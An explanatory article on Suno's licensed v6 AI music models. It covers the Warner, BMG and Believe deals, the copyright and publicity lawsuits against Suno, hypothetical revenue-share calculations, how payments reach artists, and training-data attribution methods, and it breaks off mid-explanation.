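# How Suno v6 pays rights holders, and its planned paid fan remixes

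## Suno, its licensing deals and the lawsuits behind them

Suno is an online service that generates songs, with vocals, lyrics and instruments, from a short written description. Mikey Shulman, its chief executive, co-founded the company in 2022. By September 2026 it had raised more than $400 million in a funding round that valued it at $5.4 billion, according to *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Suno built its early models without licences from the major record companies, and labels, publishers and musicians sued. On September 9, 2026, it launched v6, a new generation of models it had developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, which had all signed licensing agreements. Suno promised these partners a share of its revenue but did not say how large. It also announced plans for products built around individual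 artists, who would choose whether to take part and would be paid if they did.

### The v6 models and the subscription plans

A user types a request, such as "a slow country waltz about a lost dog", and Suno returns two versions of a finished song. With v6, users can also start from a sound recording, a picture or a video. They can then revise the song in plain language, for example by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or changing a single word of the lyrics.

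*Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes three new models. The flagship, v6, is meant to give polished, predictable results, while v6-wild gives more varied and surprising ones. Both are available only to subscribers to Suno's two paid plans, Pro and Premier. A faster, lighter model, v6-mini, is open to everyone, including free users. Reuters reports that Pro costs $8 a month and Premier $24 in the United States, but does not say whether those rates require paying for a year at a time. Suno said it would retire all its previous models as v6 rolled out.

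### Two copyrights in one song

Recorded music carries two separate copyrights, and most of the disputes around Suno depend on that distinction. One copyright protects the composition, which is the melody and words, and the other protects a particular recorded performance of it. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", and Whitney Houston later recorded it. Anyone who copies Houston's recording also copies Parton's composition, and ordinarily needs permission for both.

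The people who make music often do not own these copyrights. Artists commonly sign their recordings over to a label in return for royalties. Songwriters make similar arrangements with music publishers, and many also join a collecting society, an organisation that licenses compositions in bulk and can go to court over them. A rights holder is whoever owns or controls one of the copyrights, such as a label, a publisher, or a musician who never signed theirs away. If a company copies a song to train a model, the label and the publisher may each have a claim as owners, while the artist and the songwriter have an interest in whatever the owners recover.

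A licence from a label therefore covers only what the label controls. It does not necessarily include the composition, which another company may own, or the singer's name, voice and likeness. In the United States, those last three fall under the right of publicity, which is state law and separate from copyright. Several of the newest suits against Suno are based on that right.

### From the 2024 lawsuit to v6

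In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, sued Suno in federal court in Boston. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the case and brought a parallel one against Suno's rival Udio. The labels accused both services of "mass infringement" and named 560 recordings in the Suno complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. They asked the court to forbid further training on their music and to award $150,000 for each recording infringed, according to the law firm Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Shulman replied that the technology was "transformative" and that Suno had designed it to produce new music, not to memorise and repeat old songs.

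Warner Music Group left the case on November 25, 2025, when it settled and became Suno's first major-label partner. The companies announced that Suno would launch "more advanced and licensed models" in 2026 and then deprecate its existing models. Suno also agreed to restrict downloads, and it bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Ten months later, nobody outside the deal knew what it contained, according to Schwarzkopp's (2026) article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*.

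Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026) reports that BMG, which is both a label and a publisher, signed in August 2026. Believe followed on September 8, the day before the launch, and its agreement has the clearest public outline. Believe distributes music for independent artists and labels, and its TuneCore platform serves musicians who release their own work. In April 2026 it had refused to distribute tracks made with Suno's models at the time. Under the new agreement, tracks that artists make with v6 become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, and music from participating artists and labels goes into the models. Those artists and labels can also opt in to new products the two companies plan to create together. Believe said that artists "who consent to participate" would receive compensation, and it attributed its change of position to progress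 in recent months.

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that all these agreements include some revenue sharing, but he would not disclose the terms (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). He also argued that the partnership's larger purpose was to let Suno build new products with artists and rights holders, and that it was a mistake to see it as a purchase of training data.

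The training data is still very important to the lawsuits. Brody gave the fullest account of it in an interview for Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). He said that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno used user data and licensed music that its partners had chosen to provide. Suno says "user data" means preferences, such as which of the two versions of a song someone picks. At launch, Suno was only beginning to add BMG's music to the models.

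Outsiders have little to check this against. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* points out that Suno named its partner companies in the announcement but did not disclose which catalogues it had used, how much music they supplied, or how the training worked. This is a large omission because the launch rested on the difference between the licensed new models and the disputed old ones.

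### Whom the v6 payments leave out

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno would share revenue with its partners from launch day. Universal, Sony and the other companies and musicians now suing Suno have no such agreement, so they get none of this revenue as claimants. Suno says v6 contains no Universal or Sony recordings. If so, those two companies contributed no training material for Suno to pay for.

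The payments also do not settle the older dispute, in which the claimants want damages for copying that took place when Suno trained its earlier models. Retiring those models does not undo the copying, and the share of v6 income paid to Warner, BMG and Believe does not compensate anyone else for it. Money for that earlier training would have to come from a judgment or a settlement.

### Universal and Sony in Boston

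Universal and Sony have continued the 2024 case, and in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the original 560. They had obtained access to Suno's training data through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. They identified their music in the data using Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their acoustic fingerprints. Music Business Worldwide reported that they described the 61,026 recordings as "only a small fraction" of the matches.

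US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so the maximum was $84 million for 560 recordings and would have been more than $9.1 billion for 61,026. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the labels hoped the larger figure would push Suno to settle and change its business model. In August Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let the labels add the extra recordings, saying that so much added complexity so late would probably prejudice Suno. He did let them add a claim about how Suno had obtained the audio.

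That claim concerns "stream ripping", which means turning a YouTube stream into a permanent file. The labels say Suno got round YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier, in breach of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing such protections. Suno admits it took training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP. It denies this was unlawful and says the labels are the wrong people to complain, since the barrier belonged to YouTube. Judge Saylor found the claim plausible enough to go forward, but said resolving it would take closer analysis of how the barrier and Suno's tools worked.

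Suno's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno relies on the first factor. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) quotes its lawyers describing training as a back-end process, "invisible to the public", that leads to a new and non-infringing product, and calling it "quintessential fair use". On this view, Suno needed no permission to copy millions of recordings because listeners never hear the copies.

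The stream-ripping claim may weaken that defence. In a lawsuit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, a federal judge accepted that training could be fair use but did not extend this protection to Anthropic's use of pirated books. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The ruling does not bind Judge Saylor, but if the labels can show that Suno acquired their recordings illegally, they can attack the defence without first persuading him that all AI training is infringement. They also seek $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

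On September 18, nine days after the v6 launch, Universal and Sony filed a separate suit, as Judge Saylor had suggested in August. It covers 60,202 more recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. This time the labels also challenged v6. They call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", alleging that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model to reproduce what an older model has learned. If so, the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into the songs those models generated, and from those songs into v6.

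The two sides disagree about how v6 was trained. Schwarzkopp reports that Shulman said on a Billboard podcast that v6 drew on the outputs of earlier versions, along with the experience and user data Suno had gained from them. Suno gave Music Business Worldwide a narrower account, saying the user data consisted of preferences between songs, not audio that users had uploaded. The labels' theory could still be right, because the songs people were choosing between came from the old models, and Suno's terms of service allow it to use generated songs to improve its models. But those terms are weak evidence that Suno did so, and learning which of two songs people prefer is different from training a model to imitate the songs. Suno's training records would settle the question. The answer also matters to the partners, because their revenue share comes from a service whose current models Universal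 and Sony want the court to find unlawful.

The labels also use Suno's licensing agreements as evidence against it. They argue that because Warner, BMG and Believe all sold Suno a licence, a market for such licences clearly exists, and a company that copies without paying damages that market. They add that the volume of AI songs dilutes the market for human recordings, and they cite a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. The licensing argument is awkward for Suno, because each new agreement it signs to win over the industry gives its opponents another example to show the judge.

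Suno answered the new suit on October 20. It again admitted taking audio from YouTube and pleaded fair use, and it accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later it asked Judge Saylor to pause the case until he had ruled on fair use in the 2024 case, arguing that the claims and facts were the same. If the labels' allegations about v6 appear only in the newer case, the older one cannot settle everything. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that, on the day of Suno's request, the judge set a new timetable for the 2024 case. It runs to June 22, 2027, the deadline for motions that could decide the case without a trial, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

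### Songwriters, publishers and independent musicians

On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and publishers. GEMA had sued in January 2025 over compositions. Schwarzkopp reports that the court rejected the idea that fair use covered the training. The ruling is not binding in Boston. Suno's licensed launch came less than six weeks after the decision. Suno disagrees with the ruling and said it would examine its options, including an appeal.

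Two other collecting societies have since taken Suno to court, Koda in Copenhagen in November 2025 and SOCAN in the Federal Court of Canada on September 2, 2026. The publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, on August 17. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. Suno was facing all three claims when v6 appeared, according to Music Business Worldwide.

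Independent musicians have also sued Suno. One of them, Anthony Justice, filed a copyright suit that Suno asked the court to dismiss. The two sides were still arguing over that request in November 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright litigation.

The latest copyright claims against Suno come from the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's catalogues. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in federal court in California. The plaintiffs say Suno infringed 859 works, and they submitted almost 50 recordings as examples, some with a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's. They want damages, a full record of the training data and the destruction of unauthorised copies, So (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*. Eminem's publisher brought a separate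 case in California around the same time. The two sets of plaintiffs are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

### Names, voices and likenesses

Besides copyright, the Presley suit invokes Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a state law that protects a person's voice as well as their image. Another suit, led by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, makes no copyright claim. Isbell, David Lowery and two other artists filed it in Boston on September 1, 2026, as a proposed class action on behalf of musicians in the same position. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they claim that Suno trained its model to "index musicians by name" so that it could produce songs in their style, and that Suno made money from their identities without permission.

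Sixteen more plaintiffs joined on November 24, among them The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. The expanded complaint relies on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law about biometric data. The new plaintiffs, who include residents of ten more states, were added to counter Suno's argument that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. On November 25 Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno wanted dismissed. The denial keeps the case alive, as Houghton (2026) says in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, but Kelley has not ruled on whether the claims are sound.

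This case bears on v6 even if all the recordings in its training data were licensed, because the plaintiffs say the model still responds to their names. When they asked for "Franz Nicolay", one of the plaintiffs, it produced accordion-led folk-punk, and a request for "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. They argue that a label can have the right to license a recording without having the right to license the person who made it. Suno says the claims have no merit and that its current models prevent direct imitation by turning an artist's name into a general description of musical traits. The Nicolay example could fit either account, since a general description of his music might also produce accordion-led folk-punk, but Colón's name in the lyrics is harder to explain that way.

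## What Suno has said it pays, and what triggers a payment

Suno promised Warner, BMG and Believe a share of its revenue but did not name the percentage, the income it applies to, or any sum of money. The public information comes from a few interviews, a leaked staff note and the companies' announcements. These sources are not fully consistent, but they suggest that a partner earns money when a customer pays Suno. Nobody at Suno or Warner described a payment owed each time a model generates a song.

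### The statements made at launch

Brody gave the most precise account. He told Music Business Worldwide that Suno would start giving its partners "a portion of our revenue" on launch day, and that the rights holders would work out how to distribute it. He gave the same timing in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner and BMG*, saying that from September 9 the partnership "starts generating revenue for our partners". Future remix products would then create "additional revenue streams" for participating artists.

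In a note to staff obtained by Axios, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that the company's artists and songwriters would get part of what Suno earns from its paying subscribers, who number more than 2 million. According to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026), Kyncl said this was the first time they could earn money from people making music as well as from people listening to it. He expected the new income to grow as Spotify, Udio and others launched their own AI products.

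Kyncl mentioned only revenue from subscribers, while Brody referred to Suno's revenue in general. The difference is probably small for now, because subscriptions are Suno's main product and v6-mini is free. It would matter more if Suno began to earn a lot from another source, such as advertisements shown to free users.

The formal announcements give less detail about payment. In his launch post, Shulman mentioned no payment for the use of v6. He wrote only that artists who join the later opt-in products will "get paid when they do". Believe promised to compensate artists who consent but gave no rate, and BMG made a similar promise to artists and songwriters who choose to participate. In *Suno推v6授權模型，AI做歌的收入怎麼分？*, an article for Taiwanese musicians on how the income is divided, 林 (2026) found no individual rates, payment schedule or list of deductions in the partners' public announcements.

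Gizmodo's *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* seems to contradict the other accounts. It summarises an interview that Brody gave to Bloomberg, and says Suno will pay labels and publishers for the copyright in the music it trains on. The labels will then decide how to divide the royalties among artists and songwriters, according to Gizmodo, which adds, "The financials of that deal are not yet determined."

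### Whether the terms are secret or unsettled

Gizmodo's account, which implies that Suno launched v6 without having agreed what it would pay, is hard to reconcile with what Brody said elsewhere. He told two outlets that the partners' income would begin on a specific day, and he declined to give Axios the terms, which implies that terms existed. Warner had signed its agreement more than nine months before the launch, and Kyncl's note called it "deftly negotiated". The companies could have started sharing revenue before agreeing on the percentage, but it would be odd for Warner to accept that from a company it had just sued.

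Gizmodo's sentence is also second-hand and ambiguous. It directly follows a description of labels dividing royalties among artists and songwriters, so "that deal" may mean the division rather than the agreement between Suno and the labels. The Next Web drew this distinction more clearly, writing that labels would receive money from launch day but that there was "no payment structure in place yet" for artists.

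Suno and its partners have probably agreed on the terms and kept them secret, but other parts of the arrangement appear to be undecided. The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) lists the formula for paying artists, the price and the launch date among the open terms of the planned remixes.

Kyncl and The Next Web still differ over artists' pay. The Next Web says artists will have to wait to be paid until a product that does not exist yet is available, while Kyncl says Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the money from Suno's existing subscribers. Both could be right if Warner receives money now and passes some of it on later. Kyncl did not say when artists would be paid, and Brody's account leaves paying them entirely to the rights holders.

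### What the money buys

Brody reportedly told Bloomberg that Suno pays for the copyright in its training music, which also seems at odds with his insistence elsewhere that the partnerships are not really about acquiring data. The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates the purpose of a payment from how the parties calculate it. A shop may pay its landlord a percentage of its sales, for example, but the rent is still for the space. Similarly, Suno could be paying for permission to train on Warner's recordings, and for Warner's cooperation on new products, while calculating the amount from its income.

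Suno trains a model over a limited period and then sells access to it for as long as customers want it. A licence for training could therefore require one payment at the start, a payment every year, or a share of whatever the finished model earns. Knowing that a licence covers training is not enough to determine which form the payment takes. STIM, a Swedish organisation that collects royalties, devised a licence to compensate musicians when developers use their works to train AI models, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*.

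Suno's payments to its partners may also include compensation for past use of their music. 林 reports that BMG's agreement covers both recordings and compositions, and that it deals with Suno's earlier use of BMG's works. Warner's agreement came with the settlement of its lawsuit. A share of future subscriptions is a strange way to measure compensation for past copying, and a lump sum would be more usual. The terms of that settlement are secret, so the revenue share Brody described may be only part of what Suno has paid.

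Music that leaves the service is another possible source of income. When Warner Music Group announced its agreement with Suno in November 2025, one of its stated principles was "reflecting the value of music on and off platform". The agreement also let subscribers buy downloads beyond their monthly limit. If Brody meant all of Suno's revenue, the partners would also get a share of the money from those extra downloads.

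### Four ways to calculate a licence payment

Under a **revenue share**, Suno would pay a percentage of its income, however many songs people made:

payment = share × revenue

If Suno earned twice as much, the partners would receive twice as much. Their payments therefore depend on Suno's pricing. If Suno cut its prices and gained no customers, the partners would receive less, even if usage stayed the same.

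Under a **per-use payment**, Suno would owe a set amount for each song a model generated:

payment = rate × number of songs

Suno would owe this payment whether or not the person making the song had paid for it. The contract would also have to define a use, including whether the two versions Suno returns for each request count as one use or two, and whether changing a single word of the lyrics counts as a use.

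A **fixed fee** is a sum agreed in advance, such as $10 million a year, that does not change with revenue or use. The partner knows what it will receive but gets no more if Suno grows during the contract, and Suno has to pay the same amount even if its customers leave.

A **minimum guarantee** puts a floor under a revenue share. Suno would pay whichever was larger, the guaranteed sum or the partner's percentage:

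payment = the larger of the guarantee and (share × revenue)

Suppose the guarantee were $40 million and the share 20% of revenue. If revenue were $150 million, the share would be $30 million, and Suno would have to add $10 million to reach the guarantee. Once revenue passed $200 million, the share would exceed the guarantee and Suno would pay the share, which would be $60 million on revenue of $300 million.

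Brody's phrase, "a portion of our revenue", describes a revenue share, and Kyncl's note fits the same method. Neither man mentioned the number of songs, which a per-use payment would depend on. A fixed fee alone would not be a portion of revenue, though Suno could pay one in addition. A minimum guarantee is harder to rule out, because Suno could promise each partner a minimum sum and still truthfully say that it shares revenue. A music company would have good reason to ask for a guarantee when licensing its catalogue to a young business facing several lawsuits.

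How people use Suno could still affect who gets the money. Once Suno has calculated the total, the rights holders might divide it according to some measure of whose music influenced the songs. A label or artist would then earn more as people made more songs influenced by their music, but the total Suno pays would stay the same.

### Suno's revenue, subscribers and output

Suno passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026. This measure projects current subscription income over a year, so Suno had not necessarily collected $300 million in the previous twelve months. The company also had more than 2 million paying subscribers, and more than 100 million people had made songs with it, according to Schmahl's *Suno v6*, which took the numbers from Suno's fact sheet at the time of the launch.

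The revenue figure was seven months old by then, and Suno had been growing quickly. *Suno*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates annual recurring revenue of $45 million at the end of 2024 and $147 million in September 2025. On those estimates, revenue roughly doubled in the five months to February. It could have been well above $300 million by September 2026, so a calculation based on the February figure may understate what the partners receive.

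Dividing $300 million by 2 million subscribers gives $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month, which is plausible given Suno's prices. The $8 and $24 prices are monthly averages for people who pay for a full year, as 林 explains. Sacra's profile, which predates v6, lists prices of $10 and $30. The $12.50 average is close to the cheaper plan's price on either list, which suggests that most subscribers are on Pro.

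The best-known figure for Suno's output is 7 million songs a day, which Blunt Magazine reported in its coverage of the Warner settlement in November 2025. At that rate, Suno's users would make about 2.6 billion songs a year. Even if subscribers had made all of them, they would average only about 105 songs each per month, and the true average must be lower because free users make songs too.

### A hypothetical payment pool

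These figures allow a rough estimate of what a revenue share might be worth. The example uses a **hypothetical 20% share**, which neither Suno nor any partner has confirmed.

pool = share × revenue = 20% × $300 million = $60 million a year

songs = 7 million × 365 = about 2.56 billion a year

pool per song = $60 million ÷ 2.56 billion = about 2.3 cents

The pool here is the total for all the partners together, before they pay any artist or songwriter. The result rises and falls in proportion to the assumed share:

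| Assumed share of revenue | Pool per year | Pool per subscriber per month | Pool per song |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $15 million | $0.63 | 0.6 cents |
| 10% | $30 million | $1.25 | 1.2 cents |
| 20% | $60 million | $2.50 | 2.3 cents |
| 30% | $90 million | $3.75 | 3.5 cents |
| 50% | $150 million | $6.25 | 5.9 cents |

Each extra percentage point adds $3 million a year to the pool and a little over a tenth of a cent to the average per song. These per-song amounts are averages because, under a revenue share, Suno would not owe a fixed 2.3 cents for each song generated. If people made 10 million songs a day and Suno's revenue did not change, the pool would still be $60 million, but the average would fall to 1.6 cents.

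That could easily have happened, since the song count comes from November 2025 and the revenue figure from February 2026. If output grew between those dates, 2.3 cents is too high for a 20% share. The figure for the pool is more reliable because it does not depend on the song count.

The pool would grow with revenue. If Suno earned $500 million a year, a 20% share would be $100 million. The average per song would rise only if revenue grew faster than the number of songs made. Suno currently earns about 12 cents per song, counting songs made by free users, and the partners' average is their percentage of that.

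The definition of revenue could matter as much as the percentage. Licensing contracts often let a company subtract sales tax, refunds, app-store commissions and similar items before it applies the share. If such deductions removed a quarter of Suno's revenue, a 20% share would produce $45 million instead of $60 million, the same as 15% of all revenue.

Suno's computing costs would make a much bigger difference. Sacra reports that computing power is the company's largest expense, several times its payroll. If the partners received a share of profit, they might get very little in a year when Suno spent heavily on training. Brody said "revenue", which normally means income before costs. If he meant that, the partners earn money even when Suno makes a loss.

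It is also unclear whether all rights holders share a single pool. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that signing more of them was "absolutely our goal". If they all share one fixed percentage, each new partner would take part of the same $60 million, and Warner, BMG and Believe would have some reason to dislike new deals. If each partner has negotiated its own percentage, Suno's total bill would rise with every agreement. The figures above assume that 20% covers everyone.

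### Heavy, light and free users

The methods differ most when customers pay the same price but make very different numbers of songs. For example, two people on the Pro plan each pay the equivalent of $8 a month. One makes 500 songs, the plan's monthly allowance in Sacra's profile, and the other makes 20. A third person uses v6-mini for free and makes 10 songs a day, the free allowance in the same profile, or 300 in a month. Suno may have changed these allowances since.

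This second hypothetical example uses a rate of 2.3 cents per use because, across all its users, Suno would then pay about as much as it would under a 20% revenue share.

| Method | Heavy subscriber: 500 songs, pays $8 | Light subscriber: 20 songs, pays $8 | Free user: 300 songs, pays nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% revenue share | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0 |
| Per-use payment of 2.3 cents | $11.50 | $0.46 | $6.90 |
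| Fixed fee | No change | No change | No change |
| 20% share with a minimum guarantee | $1.60 if the share exceeds the guarantee | $1.60 if the share exceeds the guarantee | $0 |

Under a revenue share, the partners receive $1.60 from each subscriber, regardless of how many songs the subscriber makes. That works out to 8 cents a song for the light subscriber and about a third of a cent for the heavy one.

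With a per-use payment, Suno would lose money on its heaviest users. It would owe $11.50 for a customer who had paid $8, even before computing costs. The customer would become unprofitable at around the 348th song of the month. Suno could respond by lowering the allowance, raising the price or negotiating a lower rate for large numbers of songs. The light subscriber would cost it only 46 cents, so the partners would earn less from that person than under a revenue share.

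Free users would be even more expensive. One who used the whole allowance would cost Suno $6.90 a month and bring in no revenue, so other users' subscriptions would have to cover the cost. Yet Suno launched v6-mini as a free model for everyone and advertised it as better than any free rival. That makes more sense if Suno doesn't owe a payment for each song made on it, but it doesn't prove this, because a per-use contract could exempt free songs or charge less for them.

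None of these three people would change a fixed fee. With a minimum guarantee, their effect depends on Suno's total revenue. In the earlier example of a $40 million guarantee, revenue of $300 million would put the partners' share above the guarantee, so each new Pro subscriber would add $1.60 a month to what Suno owes them. If revenue fell below $200 million, Suno would still owe the $40 million, and one more subscriber would not increase it.

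The weakness of a revenue share for rights holders is that free users bring in no revenue to share. Brody told Engadget that the whole v6 family, including v6-mini, was trained on licensed music. A free user can therefore make hundreds of songs with a model trained partly on Warner's recordings without adding to Warner's income. The partners have to hope that enough free users eventually subscribe.

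Some evidence suggests that free users might upgrade. Sacra reports that nearly half of first-time users reach the free plan's limit. Far fewer pay. Suno's two million subscribers are about 2% of the 100 million people who have used it, although this comparison is a little unfair because the larger figure includes everyone who has ever tried the service. The Warner agreement also led to a ban on downloading songs made on the free plan, which gives free users another reason to upgrade. In the hypothetical case, each free user who moved to Pro would be worth $1.60 a month to the partners, even if that user never made another song.

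## How the money is divided among labels, artists and songwriters

Suno pays its partners and leaves them to pay everyone else. Singers and songwriters who want to know what v6 will earn them first need to know whether their music is in it.

### Whose music is in v6, and who agreed to it

Warner chose which of its recordings Suno could train on. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that rights holders manage the licensed data and that Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over". He did not say whether Warner had asked its artists. When Rolling Stone pressed him on how the training tracks had been selected, he again said that the choice was Warner's. Suno did not disclose the number of tracks or whether artists had opted in individually.

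When it announced the Suno agreement in November 2025, Warner Music Group said artists and songwriters could decide whether new AI songs used their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list does not include model training, so a Warner singer could apparently refuse to lend her voice to a remix and still have her recordings used to train v6.

Whether Warner needed her permission depends on her contract. A label that owns a recording can often license it without consulting the performer, but established artists sometimes negotiate a veto over some uses.

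Believe and TuneCore put more emphasis on consent. Their agreement covers music from artists and labels that choose to take part, according to Music Week. However, if a small label that distributes through Believe opts in, its artists may have no more say than Warner's do. Consent is clearest for TuneCore musicians who release their own work, because they usually hold the rights themselves.

Even a very large company can ask its artists individually. Universal, which has a licensing deal with Udio but not Suno, lets its artists opt in or out of AI training, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*.

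### What users contributed

Besides licensed music, v6 drew on user data, which Suno says consists of preferences between pairs of songs. A developer with millions of these preferences can adjust a model to produce more of what people tend to pick, though the preferences themselves contain no music.

Brody gave much of the credit for v6 to this tuning and Suno's research. He said many of the things that improve the models are "actually not the data it is trained on". He was explaining how v6 could outdo its predecessors without Universal's and Sony's recordings, but the claim also helps Suno in negotiations, because the owners of licensed recordings have a weaker case for a larger share if v6 depends less on those recordings.

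Suno's terms of service would let it train on much more than preferences. They give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to what users submit and generate, and let it train on submissions without further permission. 林 notes that this licence is royalty-free. A musician who uploads a demo therefore does not become a partner or earn a share of revenue, even if Suno later trains on it.

### From Suno to the artist

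A payment from Suno passes through several stages before it reaches a musician:

1. Suno pays the partner its share of revenue.
2. The partner divides the money between recordings and compositions.
3. On each side, it assigns the money to catalogues or individual tracks.
4. It applies the percentage in each artist's or songwriter's contract.
5. It subtracts anything the musician still has to earn back, and pays out the rest.

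The second stage matters most to songwriters. BMG's agreement covers both recordings and compositions, and Warner owns both record labels and a large music publisher, Warner Chappell. Neither company has published how it splits the money between recordings and compositions. Recordings earn several times as much as compositions in streaming, but partners don't have to divide Suno's money the same way. Songwriters could argue for a larger share than they get from streaming, because a model that learns melodies, chord changes and lyrics is learning from compositions.

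Many songs also have several writers with different publishers. Warner may own a recording but only half of the composition, while a company that has no agreement with Suno owns the other half. Brody says v6 contains no Universal data, but he did not explain how Suno treats a Warner recording of a song that Universal's publishing arm partly controls.

The last stage is recoupment. When a label signs an artist, it usually pays an advance and covers costs such as studio time, then keeps the artist's royalties until they add up to those sums. If the records fail, the artist does not normally have to repay the balance from their own money, but may go years without royalties.

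For example, suppose $100 of Suno's money is assigned to one song. **Every figure in this example is an assumption**, because the partners have not disclosed theirs. One company controls both copyrights and allocates $80 to the recording and $20 to the composition. The singer wrote the song alone. Her recording contract entitles her to 20%, and her publishing contract entitles her to 75%. In the first case, she has recouped. In the second, she still has $50,000 to earn back on the recording side but nothing on the publishing side.

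| | Recouped | Unrecouped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recording income | $80 | $80 |
| Her 20% royalty | $16 | $16 |
| Royalty paid in cash | $16 | $0 |
| Royalty credited against her balance | $0 | $16 |
| Composition income | $20 | $20 |
| Her 75% share, paid in cash | $15 | $15 |
| **Cash she receives** | **$31** | **$15** |
| **Cash the company keeps** | **$69** | **$85** |

The unrecouped singer's balance falls from $50,000 to $49,984. At that rate, her song would have to earn $312,500 in recording and composition income before she received any cash as a performer. If someone else had written the song, that songwriter would get the $15 and she would get nothing for now.

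How much she receives depends on how her contract classifies the money. Some recording contracts pay artists a much higher percentage of licensing income than of income from ordinary sales and streams. If hers paid half of licensing income, and Suno's money counted as that, her royalty would be $40 instead of $16. The amount also depends on the split between the two copyrights. If each earned $50 and her percentages stayed at 20% and 75%, she would receive $47.50 if she had recouped and $37.50 if she had not.

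### Dividing money that no particular song earned

The example started with $100 already assigned to a song, but a revenue share is a single sum covering the partner's whole licensed catalogue. Neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed exactly how it will distribute the money, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*.

A label could divide the sum by each artist's share of its streams, equally among the licensed tracks, or by attribution, which means estimating how much each recording influenced what Suno's users generated. Suppose a label has $100,000 to divide among 1,000 licensed tracks. A pop star made 10 of them and gets 30% of the label's streams, while a jazz guitarist made 40 and gets 0.5%. Suppose also that attribution credits the star with 5% of the influence and the guitarist with 3%.

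| Method | Pop star | Jazz guitarist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of streams | $30,000 | $500 |
| Equal amount per track | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Attribution | $5,000 | $3,000 |

Dividing the money by streams would be easiest for labels. Streaming services already pool their subscription income and divide part of it by plays, as Planet Money explains, so labels have the numbers and the accounting systems. But a song's stream count doesn't measure how much a model learned from it. A hit played a billion times might teach a model no more than an obscure track that appears in the training data just as often.

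Paying the same amount for each track requires only a list of the licensed recordings, and musicians could check the payments if the label published that list. It would also reward quantity, because an artist with four remixes of the same single would earn more than an artist with one good version.

Attribution would come closest to paying people for what they contributed, provided that someone could measure it.

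### How attribution works

The most direct way to measure a recording's influence on a generated song would be to retrain the model without that recording and see how the song changed. Doing that for every recording in a large catalogue would cost too much, so researchers use cheaper approximations.

Many of these shortcuts rely on gradients. During training, each recording nudges the numbers inside a model, and that nudge is the recording's gradient. Researchers can also calculate the nudge that would make the model more likely to produce a particular finished song. If the two nudges point in the same direction, the recording gets a high score for that song.

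Another shortcut is unlearning, in which researchers make the model forget a generated song and then check which training recordings it handles worse. Choi and colleagues applied this to music models in 2025. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) reports that existing versions of the method rely on approximations and are sensitive to their settings, and it proposes improvements.

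Gradient scores detect some of the real influence that training clips have on a model. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, tested nine versions of these methods on four music models, which they had trained further on 30,000 ten-second clips. For two of the methods, they repeated the training without the highest-scoring 10% of clips. The resulting models assigned lower probabilities to the relevant songs than models trained without a random 10% did.

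The difficulty is in what a score represents. Han and colleagues divided each one into three parts:

score = global + group + specific

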